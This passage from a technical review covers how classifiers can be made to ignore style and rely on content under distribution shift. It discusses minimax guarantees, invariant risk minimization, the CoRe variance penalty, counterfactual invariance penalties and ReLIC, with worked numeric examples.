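| Variation in strength | Match between coordinates and factors | Prediction from all coordinates (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Moderate variation improved the match, but strong variation ruined the representation. Stronger variation also made the typical shifts larger, so the test can't separate the effect of variation strength from that of shift size. On rendered scenes, Smith gave each of three hues its own pair of coordinates with equal fingerprints. On average, each pair predicted its own hue best, but with an R² of only about 0.50, so the coordinates were grouped by hue imperfectly. The augmentations in all these tests targeted known factors, and none of the images were natural photographs.

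### What a classifier needs

Captions and partial views can directly supply the content block that a classifier needs, provided the block contains whatever determines the label. The classifier gains little from individual coordinates. In the dSprites results, moderate variation in strength made each coordinate much easier to interpret but did not improve prediction from all of them together. Individual coordinates are useful mainly for editing, such as moving a figure without resizing it. Recovering style helps with generation and translation between domains, where a program has to combine the content of one image with the style of another. It also helps when the task is still unknown, because a later user can decide whether to discard colour.

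The table sets the results side by side.

| Data | Assumption that does the work | Idea of the proof | What the theorem identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (Daunhawer and colleagues) | Both share the content exactly; private variables are independent | Encoders that agree can't use what only one modality contains | Content block |
| Many partial views (Yao and colleagues) | Each view determines its own variables; positive joint density | The same argument for every group of views | The block each group shares; further parts if independent |
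| Unpaired domains (Kong, Xie and colleagues; Xie, Kong and colleagues) | Independent variables; 2n_s + 1 domains; domain variability | Matched distributions exclude style; changes in density separate the style variables | Content block and single style variables, but no finite set of domains meets the variability condition literally |
| Unpaired domains, unknown dimensions (Shrestha and Fu) | Independent blocks; domain variability | Matched distributions exclude style; sparsity keeps content out of the style outputs | Content and style blocks, with the same reservation |
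| Unpaired domains, dependent content and style (Timilsina and colleagues) | Content and style move the image at right angles; domain variability | Any content in the learned style would break the right angle | Content and style blocks, with the same reservation |
| Structured augmentations (Eastwood and colleagues) | Each augmentation changes its own style variable | Each space agrees under all augmentations but one; joint entropy prevents copies | Content block and single style variables |
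| Recorded strengths (Smith) | Normally distributed fluctuations with distinct variance responses | Mixed coordinates become correlated at some strengths | Single content variables |

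## What does a classifier that uses only content guarantee, and at what price?

Suppose one of these methods has worked, so that an encoder g returns ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. We then train a classifier k on ĉ, using ordinary labelled images. Its output is k(h(c)), which depends on an image only through its content.

### The same risk under every style intervention

Provided style has no influence on the label, a style intervention leaves the joint distribution of content and label, P(c, y), as it was. Under any distribution F that such an intervention produces, the classifier's risk is

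R_F(k) = E_F[ℓ(y, k(h(c)))].

Style doesn't appear inside the expectation, and c and y have the same joint distribution under every F. The risk is therefore the same for every F, whatever the loss and however large the change in style.

The argument holds only if ĉ = h(c) for the new styles as well as the old ones. An encoder such as c + max(0, s − 5) fails this condition because its output depends on style when s exceeds 5, which almost never happens in training images. The argument also covers only images that f can produce, which excludes most of the small perturbations studied in the literature on adversarial examples.

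Using h(c) in place of c can make a simple classifier less accurate, though not one flexible enough to undo h. Let the content be a position (a, b) with independent standard normal coordinates, and let the label be the sign of a, so a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Let h rotate each point about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. We can undo this because rotation leaves the distance unchanged. But the boundary between the classes becomes a spiral, and the best straight line gets only about 83% of the labels right.

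The 83% figure would stay the same under every style intervention, but so would the accuracy of a classifier that labels every image "horse". Constant risk is easy to achieve, so justifying the use of content requires comparing the content-only classifier with others.

### No classifier has a better worst case

Let k* be the content-only classifier with the lowest risk, and let 𝓕 be a set of test distributions that all share the same P(c, y). Suppose 𝓕 includes a distribution F₀ in which style is independent of content and label together, as it would be if someone recoloured every animal at random. Then no classifier has a lower robust risk than k*, even if it uses the whole image:

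sup over F of R_F(k) ≥ R_F₀(k) ≥ R_F₀(k*) = sup over F of R_F(k*).

The first inequality holds because the largest risk over a set is at least the risk on any one member. For the second, we fix style at some value s₀. The output k(f(c, s₀)) then varies only with content, so k acts as a content-only classifier and can't have lower risk than k*. Under F₀, content and label have the same joint distribution at every s₀, so the inequality still holds when we average over styles. The final equality follows from the guarantee of constant risk.

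Statisticians call k* minimax optimal because it minimises the maximum risk. The proof also works under a weaker condition on F₀, that style adds no information about the label once we know the content.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a theorem of this kind for predicting a number Y from observed variables X, using data from several training tasks. The theorem holds under the following conditions.

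- **(A1)** For some subset S* of the variables, the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every training task.
- **(A1′)** It is also the same in the test task.
- **(A2)** Y is a linear function of the variables in S* plus noise, where the noise is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every task.

According to the theorem, regressing Y on the variables in S* and giving all others zero weight minimises the worst-case expected squared error among linear predictors. The worst case is over all test distributions that satisfy (A1′) and have a density with respect to the same product measure, a condition that roughly excludes exact ties between continuous variables. A second version drops (A2) and extends the comparison to all continuous predictors.

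For each test distribution Q, their proof builds a counterpart of F₀ that keeps Q's joint distribution of Y and the variables in S*, and redraws the other variables independently of both. Any other predictor has at least as much error on this new distribution as the proposed predictor has on Q. The proof requires only that the distribution of Y given S* stay fixed, so unlike the version above, it allows the distribution of the variables in S* to change. The optimal predictor's error may then vary across test distributions.

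The content of a photograph is not a subset of its pixels, so the theorem applies to images only after an encoder has extracted ĉ. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang et al., 2020) states a version for a representation of the input. This version requires that the mean and variance of the target, given the representation, are the same in every environment, and that the variance is also the same at every value of the representation. In at least one environment, the rest of the input must be uninformative.

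That last requirement matters, and Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give an example that fails it. The label is a fair coin flip. We can think of the example as a camera that an adversary sets to sharp or blurred, perhaps after seeing the label. A detector reports the label correctly when the picture is sharp, and wrongly with probability p < ½ when it is blurred. Neither the camera setting nor the detector's report has a stable relation to the label, so a predictor that relies only on stable relations must always give a probability of one half.

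The purely invariant predictor has a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), of 0.25. Another predictor could treat the report as certain when the picture is sharp and as correct with probability 1 − p when it is blurred. Its Brier score is at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 if p is 0.1, whatever the adversary does. Blurring weakens the evidence without eliminating it, so 𝓕 contains no F₀ and the purely invariant predictor is far from the best.

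### Digits that match 75%, colours that match 90%

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduces a test in which a classifier can use either content or style to predict the label. The test puts images of the handwritten digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other, flips a quarter of the labels at random, and then colours each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set.

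In the training set with 90% agreement, the colour (style) matches the label 90% of the time, and the digit's shape (content) matches it 75% of the time. When the two indicate different classes, the colour alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for its class, while the shape alone gives odds of only 3 to 1 for the other. The most accurate rule on this training set therefore always predicts the class indicated by the colour.

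| Rule | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 50% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

At 50%, the colour is random and independent of both the shape and the label, so this distribution is F₀. No classifier can exceed 75% accuracy on it. If F₀ is one of the test distributions, 75% is the highest worst-case accuracy any classifier can achieve.

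The theorem holds whenever some mixture of the test distributions can serve as F₀, even if 𝓕 doesn't contain F₀ itself. For example, if we mix equal numbers of images from the 90% and 10% distributions, the colour matches the label half the time. A classifier's accuracy on this mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two distributions. That average can't exceed 75%, so its accuracy on at least one of them must be 75% or lower.

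Trained networks came close to these figures. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the two training sets combined and 17.1% on the test set, while a network that saw only greyscale digits scored 73.5% and 73.0%. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) describes scoring the task instead by the worst accuracy over ten test settings drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the setting is the rate at which colour matches the label, the lowest of ten draws averages one eleventh, or about 9%, so a classifier that follows colour would do about as badly as on the reversed test set.

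### When style stays useful

If the colour keeps matching the label 90% of the time, a classifier that ignores it loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, and its protection against a change in colour is never used. The minimax theorem doesn't justify that loss if we know that style can shift only a little.

Suppose the colour matches the label at least 80% of the time in every allowed distribution. Following the colour then guarantees 80% accuracy, while following the shape guarantees only 75%. Every mixture of the allowed distributions also has a match rate of at least 80%, so none can serve as F₀. Following the colour gives the better accuracy guarantee whenever the minimum match rate is above 75%.

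Even a weaker floor helps a classifier that reports probabilities. With a floor of 60%, a predictor that uses only the shape gives the shape's class a probability of 0.75 and has a Brier score of 0.188. If we combine both clues as if the match rate were exactly 60%, the shape's class gets a probability of 0.82 when the colour agrees and 0.67 when it doesn't. The score is then 0.182 at a match rate of 60% and improves as the rate rises, so this small gain is guaranteed as long as the floor holds.

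Kühne and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with linear relations and normally distributed noise. A predictor that used every variable did well when an adversary could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as the permitted changes grew. The errors of two predictors based on invariant variables stayed constant. In a second experiment, on a physical light tunnel, the adversary could alter two of the sensors, and the predictor that used every sensor again did worst under large changes.

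Relying on a floor is risky because the floor may be wrong. If the match rate falls to 60%, following the colour scores 60%, and if it falls to 10%, following the colour scores 65 points less than following the shape. It scores only five points more when the rate is exactly 80%. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove the general version for regression in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. A predictor designed for one set of interventions does at least as well in the worst case as the true causal function if the actual interventions come from that set, but it can do worse if they don't.

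Christiansen and colleagues also model the target as a causal function of the observed variables plus noise, and allow hidden variables to link the noise to those variables. They show that if a predictor's worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's, its mean squared distance from that function is at most four times the variance of the noise. In this report's terms, if content determines the target almost exactly, a predictor gains little from using style, even when style shifts are small.

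Someone who can't specify a minimum acceptable accuracy still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the strongest protection that doesn't considerably raise the loss on validation data (held-out images from the same source as the training set). This limits in advance how much accuracy is lost, but it doesn't show how large a shift the classifier can handle.

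### When the ideal classifier already ignores style

Under the logarithmic loss, which penalises a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, the price of ignoring style has an exact formula:

I(y; s | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, s).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label that remains when we know only the content, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the style. For the digits with 90% agreement, they are 0.81 and 0.40 bits, so ignoring the colour leaves 0.41 bits more uncertainty per image.

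The price is zero exactly when the label is independent of style given content. In that case, and if the mixing function is invertible, we have

P(y | x) = P(y | c, s) = P(y | c).

The first equality holds because an invertible f makes knowing the image the same as knowing its content and style. The second is the independence assumption. The best possible classifier on raw pixels therefore already ignores style wherever training data exist, without having to separate it from content first. This holds even if content and style are strongly correlated. For example, if annotators label animals by shape alone and 99% of the elephants are grey, the ideal prediction for a brown elephant is still "elephant".

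The coloured digits don't satisfy the assumption, because their colour depends on the final label, including the random flips, and so carries information about those flips that the shape lacks. If the researchers had instead painted the digits to match the shape's class 90% of the time, the colour would match the final label in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images. But it would add no information about the label beyond what the shape provides, so the ideal classifier would ignore it.

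Ahuja and colleagues make the same distinction between kinds of data. If the label depends on the whole input in the same way everywhere, ordinary training and a method designed to find invariant predictors approach the same solution as the data grow. Ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data in the models they study where a hidden common cause links label and style, or where the label influences style. They note that images labelled by people may often lack the second kind of link.

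In their theorems about paired views, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that almost every combination of content and style is possible. If the label also depends on content alone, the ideal classifier ignores style across essentially the whole data manifold, so isolating content would be unnecessary with unlimited labelled images. The benefit pairs can offer in this setting is learning the same invariance from fewer labels.

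### Why trained classifiers use style anyway

Real classifiers often rely on style even when the label doesn't depend on it, and one reason is that some combinations of content and style are missing from the training data. If the data contains only grey elephants and brown horses, P(y | x) is undefined for a brown elephant. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) points out that style can easily separate the training classes perfectly when there are many style variables. In one of the paper's models, this is likely when there are fewer than half as many training environments as style variables, so 100 style variables would require at least 50 environments to avoid it.

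Christiansen and colleagues show that test inputs outside the range of the training data always require a further assumption, such as that the target function continues in a straight line. They view data augmentation as one way to widen that range.

A sample may also lack the right combinations even when they exist in the population. If 1% of elephants and horses have the other animal's usual colour, a training set of 200 images has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Even a predictor based on invariant variables makes errors where data are scarce. In a nonlinear simulation by Kühne and colleagues, the adversary exploited such errors by moving inputs towards regions where the fitted function was wrong, though more training data reduced the damage.

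Finally, a learning algorithm may rely on style even when content would fit the training set just as well. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. Suppose that every feature is either 1 or −1, that one content feature always matches the label, and that 2,500 style features each match the label 60% of the time, independently of one another.

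An equally weighted vote of the style features, scaled so that the squared weights sum to one, gives the correct class an average lead of 10, with a standard deviation of about 1. The smallest lead among 10,000 training examples is about 6, while the content feature alone gives a lead of 1. The maximum-margin combination of the two therefore gives the vote about six times as much weight as the content feature. If each style feature later matches the label only 40% of the time, the vote reverses and this classifier is almost always wrong, even though the content feature still predicts the label perfectly.

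Style can do harm even if it is uncorrelated with the label. In another example from the same paper, one observed coordinate is the sum of a content feature and a style feature. Let content be 1 or −1, matching the label, and let style lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in training. The sum then always has the correct sign, so a classifier can use it without making training errors. If style then increases by 2, the sum is positive for every example.

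### Changes that the guarantee does not cover

Constant risk depends on a fixed P(c, y), and new data can change either P(c) or P(y | c). Suppose a content-only classifier for X-rays is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children. In a hospital where 90% of the patients are adults, its accuracy is 91.5%. If half are children, its accuracy falls to 77.5%, though style plays no part in the fall. The result of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues still applies if the relation between content and label is the same in both groups, but it concerns the worst case over a set of distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy stays at 91.5%. The variance condition of Ahuja and colleagues does guarantee constant squared error, because it assumes that the target is equally hard to predict at every value of the content.

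When the class influences the content, as in the model of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, a change in how common the classes are also changes P(y | c). Suppose a classifier detects 80% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 93.5% if 10% of patients are ill and 87.5% if half are. The two rates stay the same, but the best threshold for a diagnosis changes, because a patient with the same shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be ill where the illness is common.

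The rule that connects content to labels can change too. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, a classifier trained on the old definition may give wrong answers on images that look exactly like its training data. This change would violate (A1′), the assumption that the test task has the same relation between content and label as the training tasks. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that this assumption can't be tested with training data, and they believe no nontrivial guarantee for an unseen task is possible without a similar assumption.

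The guarantee is also relative to the designers' choice of what counts as content and what counts as style. A classifier of bird species that treats plumage colour as style will have the same risk under every recolouring, but that risk will be high for species that differ only in colour. The opposite mistake is to count something irrelevant as content, such as a stamp that a hospital puts on its X-rays and that no augmentation alters. A classifier can use the stamp to guess the diagnosis and still have the same risk under every change in what its designers called style.

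## How are classifiers trained to ignore style, and how well do they do it?

The guarantees for content-only classifiers are useful only if training can produce such a classifier. Researchers have tried three methods. The first trains an encoder to discard style, using unlabelled pairs of views, and later fits a classifier to the encoder's output. The second penalises a classifier for scoring labelled images of the same object differently. The third penalises statistical dependence between the prediction and a style variable recorded for each example, such as whether a review is positive or negative.

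### The conditional variance penalty

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's method, CoRe, starts from labelled images, some of which also have an identifier, such as the name of the person in a photograph. It groups images that share both a class and an identifier. If the task is to detect glasses, two photographs of the same woman in glasses should get the same score, but a photograph of her without glasses should get a different one, so it goes in a separate group. An image without an identifier forms its own group.

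Let S₁, …, S_m be the groups, and let k(x) be the score that the classifier computes for an image before converting it to a probability. The penalty is the average variance of the scores within a group:

Ĉ(k) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{i in Sⱼ} (k(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²

Here |Sⱼ| is the number of images in group j and μⱼ is their mean score. Training minimises the average classification loss plus λ·Ĉ(k), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled images.

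If the two photographs of the woman in glasses get scores of 3 and −1, the variance of their group is 4, while scores of 1.2 and 0.8 give a variance of 0.04. For any pair, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, so the penalty is an alignment loss applied to the classifier's output. This loss needs no entropy term to prevent collapse, because a classifier that gave every image the same score would have a high classification loss.

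A classifier could also lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which would leave its decisions unchanged. To check for this, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen measured the ratio of the variance within groups to the variance between them. A standard penalty on the size of the network's weights reduced both variances but not their ratio. CoRe reduced the ratio, so scores for the same person varied less relative to scores for different people.

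### What the penalty guarantees

Their first theorem concerns a simple model in which style has a linear effect on the image:

x = r(c) + W·s

The function r gives the part of the image that depends on content, and the matrix W turns style variables into changes in the pixels. The classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ and score k(x) = θᵀx. Shifting style by δ changes the score by θᵀWδ. Unless Wᵀθ = 0, a large enough shift can push the scores of one class arbitrarily far in the wrong direction. The logistic loss then grows without limit, so the worst-case loss over all shifts is infinite.

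By Theorem 1, ordinary pooled training has an infinite worst-case loss with probability one. As the sample grows, the worst-case loss of the penalised classifier, with λ taken to infinity, approaches the lowest that any θ can achieve. The theorem assumes that style has positive density near zero within each group, that the columns of W are linearly independent, and that the probability of having at least as many grouped examples as style variables approaches one. A pair counts as one grouped example, and a group of three counts as two.

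Pooled training fails because some direction of style always predicts the label slightly by chance in a finite sample, so the weights on style almost never cancel exactly. An infinite penalty requires equal scores within every group. In this model, two images in a group have the same content and differ only by W times a difference in style, so θ must be perpendicular to W times that difference. With enough grouped examples, the differences in style cover every direction of style, so Wᵀθ must be 0.

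The result for pooled training is less serious than it sounds, because if shifts are unlimited, even a classifier that gives style a weight of one in a million has infinite loss. A CoRe classifier with a finite λ generally does too.

Theorem 2 covers small shifts and finite penalties. Let ξ be the largest permitted average squared shift, in units of the natural variance of style among images of the same object, and let 𝓕_ξ be the set of distributions that such shifts can produce. Then

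sup over F in 𝓕_ξ of E_F[ℓ] = E[ℓ] + √ξ·C + O(max{ξ, ζ}),

where C is the average standard deviation of the loss within a group and ζ is an upper bound on the natural variance of style. The first two terms are the training objective with λ = √ξ and C as the penalty. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 among photographs of the same person. A shift of 0.2 natural standard deviations, or ξ = 0.04, then raises the worst-case loss by about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. To guard against shifts twice as large, we would double λ.

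The proof relies on the loss changing in proportion to small changes in style. The natural variation within a group therefore shows how sensitive the loss is to style, and so how much a shift of a given size can raise the loss.

The result is weak with the error term as stated. C is at most of order √ζ, so the penalty term is at most of order √(ξζ), which never exceeds the larger of ξ and ζ. But the proof seems to support a smaller error, of order ζ(ξ + √ξ), if style rarely takes extreme values. The penalty term then dominates the error when images of the same object vary little in style.

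Neither theorem covers the deep networks and large shifts in most of the experiments. Most of those experiments also penalised the variance of the score, as in the formula for Ĉ, rather than the standard deviation of the loss.

### Tests with a reversed correlation

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen began with two toy problems in the plane, each with 20,000 training points, of which 500 were grouped examples. In the first, style moved the points along a straight line. In the second, distance from the origin was content and angle was style. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way made no errors on new points from the training distribution, but their error rates rose to about 51% and 58% when the style changed. The penalty with λ = 1 reduced both rates to about 0%. In the second problem, weaker penalties also fitted the training data well, but only λ = 1 gave the circular boundary needed to classify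 the test data correctly.

The image experiments similarly correlated a style variable with the label in training and reversed the correlation in a second test set. Each pair of figures in the table gives the error without the penalty, then the error with it.

| Task | Style correlated with the label | Error, same correlation | Error, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | Image quality | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% |
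| Adult or child (stick figures) | Amount of movement | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2% → 6% | 39% → 24% |
| Man or woman, using features from a larger pretrained network | Glasses | 6% → 6% | 30% → 22% |

The penalty helped whenever the correlation reversed, and 50 pairs were enough for the stick figures. But the penalised network's errors on the two glasses tests were 13% and 28%, and a classifier that ignored image quality would have roughly the same error on both, so the network still relied somewhat on quality or on something that changed with it. The penalised network that told elephants from horses came closer to ignoring style, since its error was about the same with natural and altered colours.

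The researchers then repeated the glasses experiment, pairing 5,000 photographs with copies of themselves at a different compression level. These pairs differed only in image quality, whereas the earlier pairs, which were different photographs of the same person, also differed in pose and lighting. The error on the reversed test set fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to the training set without the penalty made almost no difference, because they were all low-quality images of people in glasses, so quality still predicted the label just as well. Data augmentation helps against such a correlation only if the added images weaken it in the pooled data, whereas the penalty also uses the information that two images show the same thing.

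Pairing can also make ordinary augmentation more efficient. In a test on handwritten digits, the training set had 10,000 originals and 200 copies rotated by 35 to 70 degrees. The penalty reduced the error on rotated test digits from 22% with pooled training to 10%. (One caption in the paper gives the 22% as accuracy, but the text gives it as error.) Pooled training needed many more rotated copies to achieve the same effect.

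The results depend heavily on which examples are grouped. In the task of telling men from women, the 500 grouped examples were half men and half women in the version shown in the table. When all of them were men, the error rose from 24% to 36% on the reversed test set and from 6% to 10% without any reversal. Grouping all images of the same class, regardless of who was in them, gave no improvement on the reversed test set. With such groups, the penalty also discourages differences in content within a class.

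In one experiment, the penalty helped even though the researchers introduced no shift. They trained networks to detect glasses on five sets of about 290 photographs, with only ten people in each set. With ordinary training, the networks misclassified 18–26% of photographs of new people, and the penalty lowered this to 15–21%. With so few people, style can correlate with the label by chance, for example if the people with glasses are outdoors more often. All these networks were small, and most had only five layers.

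### Penalising dependence on a recorded variable

Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect are harder to make for text than for images. Rewriting a product review so that only its sentiment changes is difficult to automate, but it is easy to record whether each review came with a high or low star rating. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied how a learner can use such a record, z.

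Veitch and colleagues call a classifier k counterfactually invariant to a variable z if k(x(z)) = k(x(z′)) for all values z and z′, where x(z) is the text we would have seen if the variable had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. If we treat everything that z influences as style, such a classifier uses only content. A learner never has both versions of a text, so it can't check the definition directly. But counterfactual invariance implies a form of statistical independence between the prediction and z, which can be tested on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that the form depends on how the data arise.

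| How the data arise | What an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label influences the features | Independence of z within each class |
| The features influence the label, and a hidden common cause may link the label to z | Independence of z overall |
| The features influence the label, and the selection of examples links the label to z | Independence of z within each class, if the association is purely spurious |

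An association is purely spurious if, once we know the content and z, the rest of the features add nothing about the label.

To see why the class matters in the first case, suppose that half of the images show elephants, half show horses, and colour matches the animal 90% of the time. A perfect classifier based on shape labels 90% of the grey images as elephants, but only 10% of the brown ones. Its output depends on colour overall, even though it never uses colour. Within each class, its output is constant and so independent of colour. If we required overall independence, the classifier would have to label the same share q of grey and brown images as elephants. Its error would then average at least 40%, by the same calculation as for the two hospitals with different rates of illness.

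When the features influence the label, the mistake can go the other way. Suppose readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or if it is about a book. Half of all reviews are well written and half are about books, independently of each other, and only the reviews of books are positive. Writing quality is then independent of sentiment overall. But among helpful reviews, all the negative ones are well written, since they aren't about books, while only half of the positive ones are. A penalty on dependence within classes would therefore count against a classifier that looks only at the writing.

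As a penalty, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions. For a binary z, the overall version is

MMD(P(k(x) | z = 0), P(k(x) | z = 1)),

and the version within classes adds up the same distance computed separately for each label.

They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing. In one test, they altered common words such as "the" according to a random binary variable, so that the spelling correlated with the label. They then switched the spelling in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. Reviewers write to explain their score, so the label influences the text, and the right condition is independence within classes. The penalty for that condition reduced the rate of changed labels to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it also reduced accuracy.

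In a more natural test, z was the star rating, a proxy for sentiment, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swap when the task was to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which influences the text. When the task was to predict how helpful readers found a review, the overall penalty was the right one, and it improved accuracy when the correlation shifted. Without a penalty, the classifier did worse than chance in that task when the label matched sentiment 80% of the time, compared with 30% in training. As with CoRe, the penalised classifiers were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

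Even the right independence condition does not guarantee invariance. In the earlier example of a figure whose learned position rotates with brightness, the learned position changes whenever the brightness does, even though the two are statistically independent. The penalty therefore does not rule out a false solution like this, although the classification loss often would, because the solution predicts the labels badly.

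The theory also assumes that content and z are associated only through the label. Suppose the class "farm animal" contains brown horses and white sheep. If a classifier based on shape is more confident about horses, its scores will vary with colour within the class. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method then discards more information than necessary. True pairs avoid this problem because a content-only classifier gives both views the same score, however strongly content and style are correlated.

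Counterfactual invariance can also reduce accuracy. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment influences length, a classifier that is invariant to sentiment can't use length, even if length predicts helpfulness everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier also has the lowest worst-case risk when the association is purely spurious, features like length add no information about the label beyond content and z, and every value of z occurs with more than one label.

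### Training the encoder before the labels are known

A pretrained encoder can serve many tasks, but its designers must decide what it should discard before they know the labels. In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) add an explicit invariance penalty to contrastive learning. Their method, ReLIC, assumes that content and style are independent and that only content influences the later labels. It treats augmentations as interventions on style.

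ReLIC starts from the same matching task as SimCLR. Under a pair of augmentations a, the similarities between representations give a probability p_a(j | i) that image j is the partner of image i, and the contrastive loss depends only on the probability for the true partner. To this loss, ReLIC adds

α·KL(p_a, p_b),

where a and b are two different pairs of augmentations, α sets the strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), which builds on ReLIC, describes the two parts as instance classification and invariant prediction.

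Suppose a batch contains photographs of two hares and a horse. Under one pair of augmentations, the encoder gives the first hare, the second hare and the horse probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 of being the first hare's partner. Under another pair, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The contrastive loss is the same because the true partner has a probability of 0.80 both times. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.11, so the new term penalises the encoder for rating the first hare as more similar to the horse under some augmentations than under others.

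Mitrovic and colleagues prove that if a representation predicts a fine-grained task in the same way under every style intervention, it also predicts every coarser task in the same way. Telling individual images apart is the most fine-grained task possible, so stability on that task guarantees stability on any later classification task. The theorem guarantees only stability, and a constant representation also satisfies its condition. To be useful, the representation must also tell the images apart, which the contrastive loss trains it to do.

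They also argue that the contrastive loss alone doesn't guarantee generalisation. This seems to conflict with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which alignment and entropy are enough to isolate content. But that theorem concerns the exact minimum with unlimited data, and an additional penalty may still help a real encoder that doesn't reach that minimum.

The experiments used ImageNet and two variants of it: ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, and ImageNet-R, which has different renditions of the same classes. The researchers trained each self-supervised encoder without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its output using clean images. Lower figures are better in the last two columns.

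| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption score on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with a slowly updated copy of the encoder | 74.8% | 70.8 | 76.2% |
| Ordinary supervised training | not listed | 76.7 | 63.9% |

The comparison with SimCLR is the most informative because SimCLR's objective is essentially ReLIC's without the penalty. ReLIC's accuracy on clean images was one percentage point higher than SimCLR's, and its corruption score was 11 points better. We would expect this if the penalty mainly reduced the influence of style. ReLIC's advantage over BYOL, which already trains two views to agree, was much smaller.

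Ordinary supervised training did about as well as the basic version of ReLIC on corrupted images, and its error on the renditions was more than 12 points lower than that of either version. An encoder trained for invariance can therefore be less robust to a change in style than an ordinary supervised network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, though, because the supervised network used labels to train every layer.

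One possible reason is that the augmentations don't resemble the change from a photograph to a drawing. Another is that invariance can give images from different classes similar representations. Mitrovic and colleagues attribute part of ReLIC's success to the fact that augmented versions of two stingray photographs can look alike. If each photograph's representation stays close to those of its augmented versions, the two photographs' representations end up close to each other, although the encoder never saw their labels. The same mechanism would bring the representations of different animals together when their crops look alike, as with the hare and the horse earlier.

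### Factor values outside the training data

The strongest claim for representations that separate the hidden factors is that they should still work on factor values and combinations absent from training. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, using 17 approaches and more than 2,000 trained models. The images showed simple shapes, rendered rooms, real objects on a robotic arm, and generated faces, all with known factors.

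Some tests used new combinations of factor values. A model might train on small hearts and large squares, for example, and then have to recognise the size and shape of large hearts and small squares. Other tests used values missing from the training data, either in the middle of a factor's range or at its end, such as the largest objects. Four approaches first trained an encoder without factor labels, three of them using related images or time order. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its output. The other approaches were supervised networks, including some pretrained on ImageNet.

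All 17 approaches struggled, and they did even worse on the more realistic images. When a factor took a value outside its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it, such as a familiar size for an unusually large object. Schott and colleagues point out that identifiability theorems guarantee a correct encoder only on the training distribution, even with infinite data. For example, the earlier encoder c + max(0, s − 5) equals c only when s ≤ 5.

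One result is more encouraging for classifiers that only need to ignore style. When a single factor was out of range, both ordinary supervised networks and methods designed to separate the factors still predicted the other factors fairly accurately. An out-of-range style should therefore have little effect on the prediction of content. New values of the content itself are harder to handle. A classifier that judges size will probably get unusually large objects wrong even if it ignores colour perfectly.

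## How robust can a classifier be when content is only partly identified?

Suppose a training set contains only grey elephants, all labelled A, and brown horses, all labelled B. The label could depend on shape, so that A means "elephant", or on colour, so that A means "grey". The training data are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm returns the same classifier.

Suppose this classifier answers A with probability p when it sees a brown elephant. That answer is right in the first world and wrong in the second, so the error rates are 1 − p and p, which sum to one. The same holds for grey horses, and therefore for any mixture of images in which shape and colour conflict. In at least one of the two worlds, the classifier's error rate on these images is therefore at least one half. No algorithm can guarantee a lower error rate on them than tossing a coin, which is wrong exactly half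 the time. If shape and colour conflict in 20% of the test images, no algorithm can guarantee an overall error rate below 10%.

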